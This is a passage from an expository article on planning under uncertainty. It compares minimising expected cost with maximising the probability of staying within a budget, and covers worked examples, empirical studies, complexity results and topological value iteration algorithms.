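Repairing is more likely to stay within budgets of 2, 3 and 4, and its advantages in probability add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75. Replacing is more likely to stay within every budget from 5 upwards, and its advantages add up to 0.75. The difference between these totals is 1, which is also the difference between the expected costs of replacing (5) and repairing (4).

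The same subtraction works for any two plans, so a plan with a lower expected cost must have a lower overrun probability at at least one budget, though it can have a higher one at many others.

### Plans that are better at every budget

The objectives agree whenever one plan is at least as likely as every other to stay within budget, whatever the budget is. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Plan X dominates plan Y if P(X ≤ b) ≥ P(Y ≤ b) for every budget b, with strict inequality for at least one b. By the summation formula, X then has the lower expected cost.

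Nie, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Providing Reliable Route Guidance using Chicago Data*, apply this definition to travel times. They cite a standard theorem that one route dominates another exactly when every traveller who never prefers a longer journey, whatever their attitude to risk, finds the first route at least as good on average. *Finding Risk-Averse Shortest Path with Time-dependent Stochastic Costs* (2017) requires any risk measure to respect dominance. Expected cost, the probability of staying within budget and CVaR all meet that requirement, so the choice between them matters only when no plan dominates the rest.

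Often neither of two plans dominates the other, because each is more likely to stay within some budgets. The commuter in Randour and colleagues' example is more likely to be on time by car if his deadline is under 37 minutes, and by train if it is between 40 and 70. Nie and colleagues searched for undominated routes on eight trips around Chicago in six periods of the week, 48 cases in all. In 17 cases they found only one undominated route, so both objectives must choose it. These were 13 of the 24 weekend cases but only 4 of the 24 weekday cases. Nie and colleagues suggest this is because lighter weekend traffic makes travel times less variable.

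A plan can have the lowest expected cost without being the best choice for any budget. Suppose a driver can cross a river in three ways.

| | Possible times in minutes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 10 or 50, with equal probability | 30 |
| Tunnel | always 32 | 32 |
| Bridge | 12 with probability 0.45, 34 with probability 0.54, 90 with probability 0.01 | 24.7 |

With a deadline from 10 to 31 minutes, the ferry has a 50 per cent chance of being on time and the bridge at most 45 per cent. From 32 to 89 minutes, the tunnel is always on time and the bridge is not. The bridge is therefore never the most reliable route for a deadline between 10 and 89 minutes, but it is a close second at many of these deadlines, which keeps its expected cost low. It suits someone who crosses often with no fixed deadline, but is a poor choice for someone with an appointment.

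Adding up the lowest overrun probability at each budget shows how much the choice of budget matters. In this example the sum is 10 × 1 + 22 × 0.5 = 21. If one route were best at every budget, the sum would equal that route's mean cost. The lowest mean cost is 24.7, so no route is best at every budget.

### Normal costs and tight budgets

When costs are normally distributed, a planner who maximises the probability of staying within budget picks the plan with the highest (B − μ)/σ, where B is the budget, μ is the plan's mean cost and σ is its standard deviation. If the budget is above the mean, a larger σ makes this ratio smaller, so between plans with the same mean the planner prefers the one with the steadier cost. If the budget is below the mean, the ratio is negative and a larger σ brings it closer to zero, so the planner prefers the more variable cost. *Stochastic Shortest Paths Via Quasi-convex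 Maximization* (Nikolova, Kelner and colleagues, 2006) studies this objective for routes with normally distributed road lengths.

Plan A (mean 10, standard deviation 0.5) and plan B (mean 9, standard deviation 4) are equally likely to stay within budget when

(B − 10)/0.5 = (B − 9)/4,

which gives a budget of about 10.14.

| Budget | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10.14 | 11 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
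| Plan A | almost 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.98 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Plan B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

For budgets below 10.14, both objectives choose plan B, which is cheaper on average and more likely to stay within budget. Above 10.14, minimising expected cost still chooses plan B, but maximising the probability of staying within budget chooses plan A. The choice matters most near a budget of 11, where plan A is about 29 percentage points more likely to stay within budget, and hardly matters at 18. Neither plan has the better chance of staying within budget at every budget level, and the same is true of any two plans with normally distributed costs and different standard deviations.

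The two objectives can also favour different plans when the budget is tight. Suppose plan B is unavailable and the alternative to plan A has a mean cost of 12 and a standard deviation of 5. With a budget of 8, this alternative stays within budget with probability 0.21, while plan A almost never does. Maximising the probability of staying within budget therefore means choosing the alternative, even though it costs 2 more on average.

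Yang and Nikolova (2015), in *Approximation Algorithms for Route Planning with Nonlinear Objectives*, note that earlier work on normal travel times assumed that at least one route had a mean below the deadline. In that case, lowering either the mean or the variance raises the chance of arriving on time. If every route's mean is above the deadline, higher variance raises that chance instead, and the problem begins to resemble finding the longest route rather than the shortest.

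Yang and Nikolova allow routes that visit a place more than once, and for such routes the normal model can lead to absurd choices. Suppose plan A is a route, the deadline is 8, and the driver can add a loop whose travel time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Adding the loop raises the calculated probability of being on time from almost 0 to 0.07, even though a loop cannot make the driver arrive earlier. This happens because the normal distribution gives the loop a 31 per cent chance of taking negative time. Nie and colleagues prove that when travel times cannot be negative, an undominated route never contains a loop. A planner with a tight budget should therefore check that an apparent gamble is not just an artefact of the normal approximation.

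### Whether the gambling is sensible

Many gambles offer a real chance of success, and taking one can be right. A traveller who is sure to miss the last flight by the usual road loses nothing by trying a short cut that might be blocked, because missing the flight means being stranded overnight whichever route they take.

The gamble is harder to defend when larger overruns do more harm. With a budget of 8, plan A overruns by 2 on average, while the gamble, which has a mean cost of 12, overruns by 4.6, counting successful runs as zero. If the aim is to minimise cost plus a fixed penalty for any overrun, the gamble is worthwhile only if the penalty exceeds about 9.4, which is nearly plan A's average cost.

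Gambling under a tight budget is a defect only if the budget objective misrepresents the harm of overspending. Someone who finds the recommended gamble reckless probably cares more about large overruns than the objective implies. It may also be possible to change the budget. With 8 to spend, even the best of these three plans exceeds the budget 60 per cent of the time. With 10.8, plan A would stay within budget 95 per cent of the time. A manager who sees the recommended plan without its probability of success has no reason to ask for the extra 2.8.

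### How large the gap can be

Suppose the budget is 100, and one plan always costs 100 while another costs 101 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Minimising expected cost selects the second plan, because its mean cost is 99.99, but that plan stays within budget only 1 per cent of the time. Maximising the probability of staying within budget selects the first plan, which always does. Choosing the second plan saves 0.01 on average but lowers the probability of staying within budget by 99 percentage points, which is a bad trade if the limit is hard.

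No plan with that mean could do worse. When costs are whole numbers, every overrun costs at least B + 1, so Markov's inequality gives

P(C ≤ B) ≥ 1 − E[C]/(B + 1).

For a mean of 99.99 and a budget of 100, the right-hand side is exactly 0.01. The formula also shows that minimising expected cost is fairly safe when the lowest mean is far below the budget. If the lowest mean is 10, the plan with that mean stays within a budget of 100 at least 90 per cent of the time, however its costs vary. The gap can be very large only when the lowest mean is close to the budget or above it.

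Swapping the probabilities produces the opposite mistake. If the second plan costs 0 with probability 0.99 and 101 otherwise, its expected cost is 1.01. A planner who maximises the probability of staying within budget still picks the certain cost of 100, which adds about 99 to the expected cost to avoid a 1 per cent chance of overrunning by 1. That probability doesn't depend on the size of an overrun, so there is no limit to how much this objective can add to the expected cost.

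### A mean limit against a probability limit

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, measured what happens when a planner limits the mean cost instead of the overrun probability. Their planner chooses from a fixed set of strategies, such as rules for when to overhaul an engine or treat a patient. It looks for the best outcome within a cost limit, so the study compares two kinds of limit rather than the two objectives.

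They tested three main rules:

- The mean-cost rule accepts a strategy if its estimated mean cost is within the budget.
- The safety margin requires the estimated mean plus κ standard deviations to be within the budget, for a chosen number κ.
- The chance constraint accepts a strategy if its estimated overrun probability is at most a chosen tolerance, 0.2 in the main tests.

Four of the five tests used simulations, so Kim and Jang could compute every strategy's true outcome and costs. One simulated patients with sepsis, another simulated tumours, and a third combined real intensive-care records with an invented outcome. The fourth used NASA data on engine wear and assumed an effect for overhauls. Kim and Jang added random errors of 15 per cent to the estimates, applied each rule, and repeated this ten times.

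In the sepsis test, cost is the number of treatments. With a budget of 12, the strategies that the mean-cost rule chose overran 42.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.6 per cent for the chance constraint. Twelve of the 21 strategies had a true mean within the budget, but five of those overran more than a fifth of the time. Under the mean-cost rule, the overrun probability rose from 20.5 per cent at a budget of 1 to 47.7 per cent at a budget of 20.

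Reducing overruns led to worse outcomes. Kim and Jang measured outcomes by regret, the shortfall in percentage points from the best strategy whose true mean cost is within the budget. They also counted how often a rule chose a strategy whose true mean cost was over the budget. The table averages both measures over the budgets they tried.

| | Regret: mean-cost rule | Regret: chance constraint | True mean over budget: mean-cost rule | True mean over budget: chance constraint |
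|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 2.5 | 16.9 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Tumour | 0.5 | 11.1 | 15.2% | 0.02% |
| Intensive care | 3.5 | 14.9 | 7.3% | 0% |
| Engine maintenance | 0.4 | 9.5 | 5.3% | 0.21% |

The values in the last two columns are much lower than the overrun rates because they count only strategies whose mean cost is over the budget. The mean-cost rule violates even its own limit because strategies with underestimated costs pass its test more easily. Regret also favours this rule because the benchmark used to calculate regret permits strategies that overrun often and doesn't count avoiding overruns as a benefit.

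Even so, the chance constraint's price in the sepsis test is very high. The outcome there is survival, and the price depends on the tolerance. With a budget of 12, the results were:

| Tolerated overrun probability | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret (percentage points of survival) | 42.0 | 36.4 | 26.6 | 16.9 | 8.9 | 2.5 |

Compared with the mean-cost rule, the chance constraint at a tolerance of 0.2 cut overruns by 30 percentage points but also cut survival by about 23 points. Survival already reflects the treatments' effects on the simulated patient, so the budget has to represent some other harm, such as a shortage for other patients. But if patients on a ward share one stock of treatments, their budget is pooled, and a limit on mean cost suits it better. The chance constraint would make more sense for a separate limit on each patient, such as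 a lifetime dose, if exceeding it did serious harm that the survival figure left out.

The loss was far smaller in the fifth test, which used a trial of notifications in an app for people trying to drink less. The planner's goal was to get people to use the app as often as possible with at most 15 notifications.

| | Estimated uses of the app | Estimated overrun probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-cost rule | 2.66 | 0.149 |
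| Safety margin | 2.28 | 0.099 |
| Chance constraint | 2.63 | 0.115 |

The chance constraint reduced the number of uses by about 1 per cent. When Kim and Jang resampled the 349 participants, the overrun probability varied much less under the chance constraint than under the mean-cost rule.

The safety margin did about as well as the chance constraint in the simulations when Kim and Jang compared them at equal overrun probabilities. The difference in regret was below one point in the three medical tests. In the maintenance test the safety margin did 5.3 points better, but they trace this to a single choice at one budget. The chance constraint's main advantage is that its setting, unlike the safety margin's κ, has a meaning people can understand. A hospital can discuss whether to accept overruns one time in five.

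A safety margin can also reject a dominant plan. Suppose the budget is 12 and κ is 2. A plan that always costs 10 passes. A plan that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so its score is 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 and it fails, although it never costs more than the first plan. The chance constraint accepts both plans because neither can exceed the budget.

Any of the rules can fail when the cost estimates are poor. When Kim and Jang used a simple regression model to predict costs in the intensive-care test, the strategies selected under the chance constraint had overrun probabilities of up to 0.324, above the tolerance of 0.2. The model's errors averaged close to zero but were large for individual strategies.

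*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar gap on a simulated navigation task with a cost budget of 25. A policy trained with a limit on the mean cost exceeded the budget in 44 per cent of runs, against 18 per cent for one trained with a limit on a utility of the cost. Part of the difference arose because the first policy's mean cost was 27.7, above its limit. The first policy also earned a higher reward, 17.8 against 13.4.

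### Real roads

Nie and colleagues used data from Chicago road sensors and toll transponders to find the best route for each required probability of being on time. From downtown to O'Hare airport in the morning peak, an ordinary main road was better than the motorway for any probability above 44 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of being on time, drivers had to allow 34 minutes on the main road and 37 on the motorway. From downtown to the southwest suburbs in the evening peak, they had to allow 27 minutes on the most reliable route for the same chance, and 36 on the motorway route that Google and Yahoo suggested.

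These savings don't measure the gap between the two objectives, because the map services' routes may not have had the lowest expected time. The motorway to the southwest suburbs was best only for on-time probabilities up to 17 per cent, so a driver minimising expected time would probably have avoided it too. The objectives are more likely to conflict on the morning trip from the northern to the southern suburbs, where Lake Shore Drive was best for probabilities up to 59 per cent and a route along main roads and then the motorway was best above that.

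The travel-time estimates are also doubtful. Nie and colleagues had little data for ordinary roads, so they estimated the variability there from motorway data, using a model that fitted poorly. They accept that this may have made ordinary roads look too reliable. They also treated delays on different roads as independent, which probably made long routes look too predictable. In their motorway data, a driver going from downtown to O'Hare in the morning rush needed 48 minutes for a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time. Using their model, they estimated that a similar route needed only 37 minutes for a 95 per cent chance.

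Niknami and Samaranayake (2014), in *Tractable Pathfinding for the Stochastic On-Time Arrival Problem*, cite earlier work showing that the route that maximises the on-time probability can be appreciably more likely to arrive on time than the route with the least expected time. They too assume independent delays, which they describe as a major concern. A more convincing test would compute both routes for the same trips, over the range of deadlines that travellers actually have, and compare their average times and lateness in journeys that people have driven. The range matters because testing plans A and B only at a budget of 11 would show a gap of 29 percentage points, while testing them only at 10 would show that both objectives favour the same plan.

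## How hard the budget probability is to compute

Even for a single plan, the probability of staying within budget can take far longer to compute than the expected cost. Suppose a plan has three independent actions that cost 3, 5 and 6, and the planner has to pay for each with probability one half. The expected cost is half the sum of the costs, or 7. To find the probability of staying within a budget of 8, the planner can list the eight equally likely outcomes.

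| Costs incurred | none | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3, 5 | 3, 6 | 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Within a budget of 8? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Five of the eight outcomes fit the budget, so the probability is 0.625. With n such actions there are 2ⁿ outcomes, or about a billion for 30 actions and more than 10¹⁸ for 60. Computing the expected cost of 60 actions still takes one pass through the list.

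### Counting subsets

In this example, the budget probability is the number of subsets of the costs that total at most B, divided by 2ⁿ. A quick way to compute it would also give a quick way to count the subsets with a particular total. For instance, five subsets total at most 8 and four total at most 7, so one totals 8. Haase and Kiefer (2015), in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems*, use this subtraction to show that the budget question is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, such as a very large sudoku.

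The problem in the title of Haase and Kiefer's paper is to decide whether at least K subsets of a list of numbers have a sum of at most B. Researchers already knew that it was NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a quick check can confirm a "yes" answer. Haase and Kiefer prove that it is PP-complete. PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomised program answers yes with probability at least one half if and only if the correct answer is yes. A PP-complete problem is in PP, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in PP.

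Suppose the links in a network have independent, whole-number delays. Deciding whether the total delay along a fixed path is at most D with probability at least τ is PP-complete. This is the budget question for a fixed plan, so that question is hard even when the costs are independent. If the costs are also normally distributed, checking one plan only requires adding up their means and variances.

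The budget question is in PP because a program can simulate the plan once and answer yes if the run stays within budget. Repeating the simulation to find the correct answer can be impractical, because the program might answer yes with probability 0.5 when yes is correct and with probability 0.5 − 2⁻ⁿ when it is not. Telling these cases apart takes roughly 4ⁿ runs, which is slower than listing the outcomes. Toda's theorem implies that a fast exact method for any PP-complete problem would also give fast methods for every problem in NP and many that seem harder still.

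Simulation is still a good way to estimate the probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 runs are enough to estimate a plan's budget probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many actions the plan has. PP-completeness therefore makes it hard to compare probabilities exactly, for example to decide whether one is 0.95 or very slightly less. Simulation is less useful when overruns are rare but disastrous, because it takes about a million runs on average to see an overrun that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

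### Policies that repeat steps

The technician who keeps trying to repair her machine may return to the same state many times. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer separate models with such cycles from those without. If no choices are left and no state can recur, the budget question is again PP-complete. If no choices are left but states can recur, Haase and Kiefer prove that the question is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

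They also prove that the version with cycles is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. PosSLP is difficult because even a short series can produce enormous numbers. For example, starting from 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with more than a billion binary digits.

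Haase and Kiefer prove their PosSLP result by representing arithmetic as path counts. If one part of a model has 3 paths through it and another has 4, a branch leading to either part has 7 paths, and a sequence through both has 12. Cycles let a run use the same part repeatedly, so even a small model can have a huge number of paths with the same total cost. The last step compares two of these counts, and for this they need a condition with several limits on the cost. The PosSLP result therefore doesn't directly cover a single budget, although their PP-hardness result does.

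In *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images*, Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey (2016) showed that the question is in the counting hierarchy even when the chain has cycles. The counting hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with PP, and algorithms for each later class can use answers to problems in the class before it. The proof groups runs by how often each transition occurs. All runs in a group have the same cost and probability, so it is enough to count them, and a formula from graph theory gives the count. Most complexity theorists believe that the counting hierarchy is smaller than PSPACE, so the question is probably not PSPACE-hard.

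PosSLP may also be easier than it seemed. Researchers had placed it in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by ChatGPT, lowers this to the second. There is little evidence that PosSLP is hard. *On the Hardness of PosSLP* (2023) shows that a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would give one for every problem in NP, but the proof assumes an unproved conjecture about polynomials. Even if PosSLP is easy, the budget question is still PP-hard.

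### Choosing a policy

Haase and Kiefer prove that when the planner still has choices to make and no state can recur, deciding whether it can stay within budget with at least a given probability is PSPACE-complete, even for a single budget. An algorithm can decide this with little memory by exploring one possible run at a time, trying every action and every result, but there may be exponentially many runs.

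Haase and Kiefer prove hardness by starting from a game in which two players take turns to take or leave the next number on a list. One player tries to make the numbers taken add up to exactly T, and the other tries to prevent it. Deciding whether the first player can always win is PSPACE-complete. Haase and Kiefer replace the first player with a planner and the opponent with chance. A planner with a budget would normally take as few numbers as possible, so they give each unit of spending a small chance of completing the task at once, and make every run that reaches the end of the list without completing it go over budget. The planner's best strategy is then to spend as much as possible without exceeding the budget, which means aiming for an exact total.

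The problem is hard partly because the best action can depend on past spending. If some optimal policy always had just one action per state, a planner could guess that policy and check it with a PP method. Haase and Kiefer point out that PSPACE would then equal a class that researchers generally believe to be smaller.

With both choices and cycles, their general problem is EXP-complete, where EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. This problem allows conditions other than a single budget, and the hardness proof uses one in which the planner must hit an exact total. They left open whether a single budget is as hard, but they proved EXP-completeness for a problem that adds a second requirement to an ordinary budget. The problem is to decide whether a policy can be certain to gain at least a given utility at no more than a given cost. A laboratory that must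 complete a fixed number of experiments within its grant faces this kind of problem.

*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) shows that the problem is also hard with a single budget. The paper considers maximising the probability of reaching a target within H steps. If every step costs 1, this is the budget objective with a budget of H. The paper proves that deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXP-complete.

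It is still unclear how hard it is to decide whether some policy achieves a stated probability, such as 0.95. Haase and Kiefer explain why their technique doesn't settle this. With cycles, a run can be exponentially long, and its probability can be so small that writing it down takes exponentially many digits. Applying their technique would require a stated probability with that many digits, which is too long to include in the problem's input. Balaji and colleagues leave a similar question open for expected rewards.

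Their main theorem shows that maximising the expected reward over a fixed number of steps is also EXP-complete, because the best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain. Minimising the expected cost of reaching a goal takes only polynomial time, with or without cycles, because one fixed action per state is enough. Under a limit on steps or spending, one action per state is not always enough, even if the objective is still an average.

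### Tables that grow with the budget

All these results measure running time against the length of the input, where the length of a number is its number of digits. A budget B has only about log B digits, but the obvious algorithm has to consider every amount up to B. For a budget of a million, which has seven digits, it has to consider every amount up to a million.

Randour and colleagues describe this algorithm for policies. It works on pairs of a state and the cost so far, recorded as a whole number from 0 to B or as a single marker for anything higher. The planner can use a linear program or a recursion over the remaining budget. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it is polynomial in the number of states and in B but exponential in the number of digits in B.

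The table shows the number of pairs for a model with 100 states and a budget of £1,000.

| Unit of cost | Budget in that unit | Digits | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pound | 1,000 | 4 | 100,200 |
| Penny | 100,000 | 6 | 10,000,200 |
| Hundredth of a penny | 10,000,000 | 8 | 1,000,000,200 |

Each extra digit makes the input slightly longer but multiplies the number of pairs by ten. When a planner minimises expected cost, an extra digit only makes the arithmetic a little slower. Randour and colleagues also note that an optimal policy for staying within budget sometimes needs as much memory as the table.

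For moderate budgets, however, the table takes far less computation than listing outcomes. In the subset example, many subsets have the same total, so the planner can count them together. With 60 actions and a budget of 1,000, the planner updates a row of 1,001 numbers 60 times. That is about 60,000 updates, compared with more than 10¹⁸ outcomes to list.

### Finding the smallest sufficient budget

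A planner may want the smallest budget that is enough with probability at least p. If the planner can check whether any given budget meets this condition, binary search finds the smallest one that does. The planner checks a budget in the middle of the possible range, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. Searching a million budgets takes about 20 checks.

The search has to start from a budget that is certain to be large enough. Haase and Kiefer provide one for models in which every policy is sure to reach the goal. Let n be the number of states including the goal, k the highest cost of one step, and q the smallest transition probability above zero. Then every policy stays within the budget

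k × ⌈n × (−ln(1 − p)/qⁿ + 1)⌉

with probability at least p, where the outer brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the technician always repairs, at a cost of 2 and with a success rate of one half. There are two states, so for p = 0.95 the formula gives 52. This is far more than she needs, because five attempts cost 10 and succeed with probability 0.969, whereas four succeed with probability only 0.9375. But a generous starting point does little harm: six checks are enough to search every whole number from 0 to 52. In larger models the formula can give an enormous budget, but its number of digits remains polynomial, and so does the number of checks.

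Finding the smallest budget that is enough with probability p can't be much easier than checking whether a given budget B is enough with that probability. B is enough exactly when the smallest budget is at most B, so a fast method for finding the smallest budget would let us check B with one comparison. The two problems are equally hard up to a polynomial factor.

Finding a budget that is certain to suffice can be easier than computing the probability that a given budget will. If the three actions in the subset example are independent, the smallest budget that always suffices is 3 + 5 + 6 = 14, which can be found without counting. For policies, Balaji and colleagues note that it takes polynomial time to decide whether some policy is sure to reach the target within H steps. However, deciding whether some policy is sure to be at the target after exactly H steps is PSPACE-complete.

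All these methods assume that costs are never negative. Piribauer and Baier's hardness result for negative costs also applies to finding the smallest sufficient budget.

### Proved and unproved barriers

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in PP, every problem in PP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in EXP. Researchers have proved that some problems in EXP are not in P. Nobody has proved that P differs from PP or PSPACE, though most researchers believe it does.

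| Question | Complexity | Is polynomial time impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given plan, or a given policy without cycles, stay within budget with probability at least p? | PP-complete | Yes, if P ≠ PP |
| Does a given policy with cycles do so? | PP-hard, in the counting hierarchy | Yes, if P ≠ PP |
| Does any policy do so, in a model without cycles? | PSPACE-complete | Yes, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Does any policy do so, in a model with cycles? | PSPACE-hard, in EXP | Yes, if P ≠ PSPACE |
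| Is a given first action optimal for a budget, in a model with cycles? | EXP-complete | Yes |
| Can any policy hit an exact total with probability at least p, in a model with cycles? | EXP-complete | Yes |

The last two barriers are certain, so no improvement in algorithms or computers will give a polynomial-time method that always finds the best first action for a budget in a model with cycles. The other barriers would disappear if P equals PSPACE, but a planner shouldn't rely on that.

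### Small budgets and coarse costs

These barriers apply to the hardest cases, in which the budget has many digits. When the budget is at most polynomial in the size of the model, a pseudo-polynomial algorithm runs in polynomial time. A city with 5,000 junctions, a deadline of 60 minutes and travel times in whole minutes has only 310,000 pairs of junction and time used, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. The commuter's problem is smaller still. For many everyday deadlines, computing the best policy takes more work than minimising expected time but is still practical.

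A planner with a large budget can often shrink the table by using coarser units. Suppose a plan has 50 actions with costs in pence and a budget of £1,000. Rounding every cost up to a whole pound makes the table 100 times smaller and adds less than £50 to the total. The calculated probability of staying within £1,000 therefore lies between the true probabilities of staying within £950 and £1,000. If those two probabilities are close, the rounding matters little. Otherwise, a plan may look too risky only because of the rounding, and the planner needs a finer unit.

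The hardest cases also depend on tiny differences in probability. In the game that Haase and Kiefer use for policies without cycles, the planner's chance of success differs by less than one part in 2^(n/2) between some lists of n numbers for which the first player can always win and some for which he can't. Few people would care about such a difference when choosing a route. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast way to find a policy whose budget probability is within 0.01 of the best.

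Small budgets and coarse costs don't help when the model itself is too large. If it has a billion states, a planner who minimises expected cost has to handle all of them, and one who maximises the probability of meeting a 60-minute deadline has to handle about sixty times as many.

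## Computing policies that respond to the remaining budget

A builder has a budget of 8 for a job with two steps. The first step costs 1 or 4 with equal probability. For the second, she can choose either a sure cost of 5 or a gamble that costs 2 with probability 0.6 and 9 otherwise.

The gamble costs 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8 on average, which is less than 5, so a builder who minimises expected cost always gambles. A builder who maximises the probability of staying within budget chooses according to what she has left. If the first step cost 1, she has 7 left and should take the sure option, which is certain to fit. If it cost 4, she has 4 left and should gamble, because the sure option would overrun.

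| Policy | Expected total cost | Probability of staying within 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure option | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Always gamble | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Choose by remaining budget | 7.4 | 0.8 |

Choosing by remaining budget costs 0.1 more on average than always gambling, and the chance of staying within budget rises by 20 percentage points.

### A recursion over augmented states

For an augmented state, made up of a state s and a remaining budget θ, let P(s, θ) be the highest probability of reaching the goal at a further cost of at most θ. Hou and colleagues calculate it from the recursion

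P(s, θ) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) P(s′, θ − c(s, a, s′)).

P is 1 at the goal if θ is zero or more, and 0 in every state if θ is negative. If an action can lead to the same next state at different costs, as in the builder's job, the sum has one term for each cost. The recursion looks like the Bellman equation for expected cost, but the cost of a step reduces the budget on the right-hand side instead of adding to the value.

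When the builder has finished the first step and has θ left, the sure option succeeds if θ is at least 5. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.6 if θ is from 2 to 8, and always if θ is at least 9. Taking the better option gives

P(halfway, θ) = 0 for θ below 2, 0.6 for θ from 2 to 4, and 1 for θ of 5 or more.

One more step back gives the answer for the whole job:

P(start, 8) = 0.5 × P(halfway, 7) + 0.5 × P(halfway, 4) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

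The same calculation works for any starting budget.

| Starting budget | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 8 | 9 | 10 to 12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure option | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gamble | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Choose by remaining budget | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tracking the remaining budget helps only if the builder starts with 6, 7 or 8. With less than 6, she may as well always gamble, and with 9 or more she can always take the sure option. If she starts with 8, she could give back 2 without lowering her chances, or ask for 1 more and be certain of success.

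If every action costs something, the remaining budget falls at each step, so P(s, θ) depends only on values at lower budgets. A planner can then start at θ = 0 and work upwards, calculating each value once. Free actions make this harder, because the agent can return to the same state with the same budget. In an example from Hou and colleagues, an agent with 4 left moves from one state to a second, free of charge, with probability 0.4, and otherwise loses any chance of finishing within budget. From the second state it gets through to an affordable last step with probability 0.3, and otherwise returns to the first, again free of charge. Its chance of success from the first state, p, therefore satisfies

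p = 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.7p),

so p is 1/6. Value iteration from p = 0 approaches this number through 0.12, 0.154, 0.163 and so on.

The starting value matters when an action only takes the agent round a zero-cost loop, because the action's equation is then p = p, which every number satisfies. Starting the calculation from 0 gives the correct answer, whereas starting from 1 would leave p at 1 and count endless looping as success.

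### Updating states in the right order

Yu, Lin and Yan's 1998 algorithm for this problem is a form of value iteration that updates every augmented state in each round. Many of these updates are unnecessary, because many values cannot change until others have. Hou and colleagues reduced the number of unnecessary updates by using topological value iteration (TVI), which Dai and co-authors had developed for minimising expected cost.

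TVI divides the states into strongly connected components. Two states belong to the same component if the agent can get from each to the other. An agent that leaves a component can never return to it, so the planner can start with the components at the end of the process and work backwards. It updates the states in each component until their values settle, and never has to update them again.

Budgets make the components small because an agent can't get back money it has spent, so all the augmented states in a component have the same remaining budget. If every action costs money, each component contains one augmented state and needs one update.

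Hou and colleagues' TVI-DFS algorithm, named after depth-first search, works forward from the initial state and budget. For the builder with a budget of 8, it considers the halfway stage only with 7 or 4 left. The resulting policy therefore covers only that starting budget. If her client adds 1 to the budget after the first step, she will have 8 or 5 left, so the planner has to run the algorithm again.

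TVI-DP, a dynamic programming algorithm, works backwards from the goal to find the best action for every state and every budget up to a chosen maximum. The builder can then look up what to do after any change to her budget, as long as it doesn't exceed that maximum. A planner can also use the results to find the smallest budget that gives a required probability of success. The algorithm needs costs of limited precision, such as whole numbers of pence.

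TVI-DP calculates only some of the entries in this table. As the budget rises, a state's probability of success can increase only at amounts that some run would use up exactly, so the algorithm updates the entries for those amounts and copies the rest from the next lower budget. For the builder, it updates the halfway stage at budgets of 2 and 5 and the start at budgets of 3 and 6. These four updates are enough for every budget from 0 to 8.

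In 2014, Hou and colleagues tested the algorithms on random MDPs with 10,000 states, two actions per state and costs from 0 to 100. They set each budget as a multiple of the minimum expected cost. These are the results for problems with one goal state, in seconds on a computer with 8 GB of memory:

| Budget ÷ minimum expected cost | Best budget probability | Value iteration | TVI-DFS | TVI-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
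| 0.25 | 0.18 | 38 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 146 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 478 | 17.6 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 941 | 27.6 | 15.3 |

At a budget equal to the minimum expected cost, TVI-DP was 48 times as fast as value iteration. All three methods find the same best probability, so the only gain is speed. The running times are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison shows how much faster a planner can be when it updates states in a good order. Hou and colleagues don't report how often the policy with the lowest expected cost stayed within these budgets, so the test doesn't show how much the extra computation improves reliability.

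TVI-DP's advantage depends on the problem. It works backwards from every goal state, so when there are many goals it considers many situations that could never arise from the actual start. On a problem about keeping a computer network running, again with a budget equal to the minimum expected cost, TVI-DFS took 27 seconds, value iteration took 224 and TVI-DP took 480. TVI-DFS is therefore the better choice for a problem with one fixed starting budget and many goal states. TVI-DP is better suited to a single goal or a budget that may change.

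### Fewer budgets and larger groups of states

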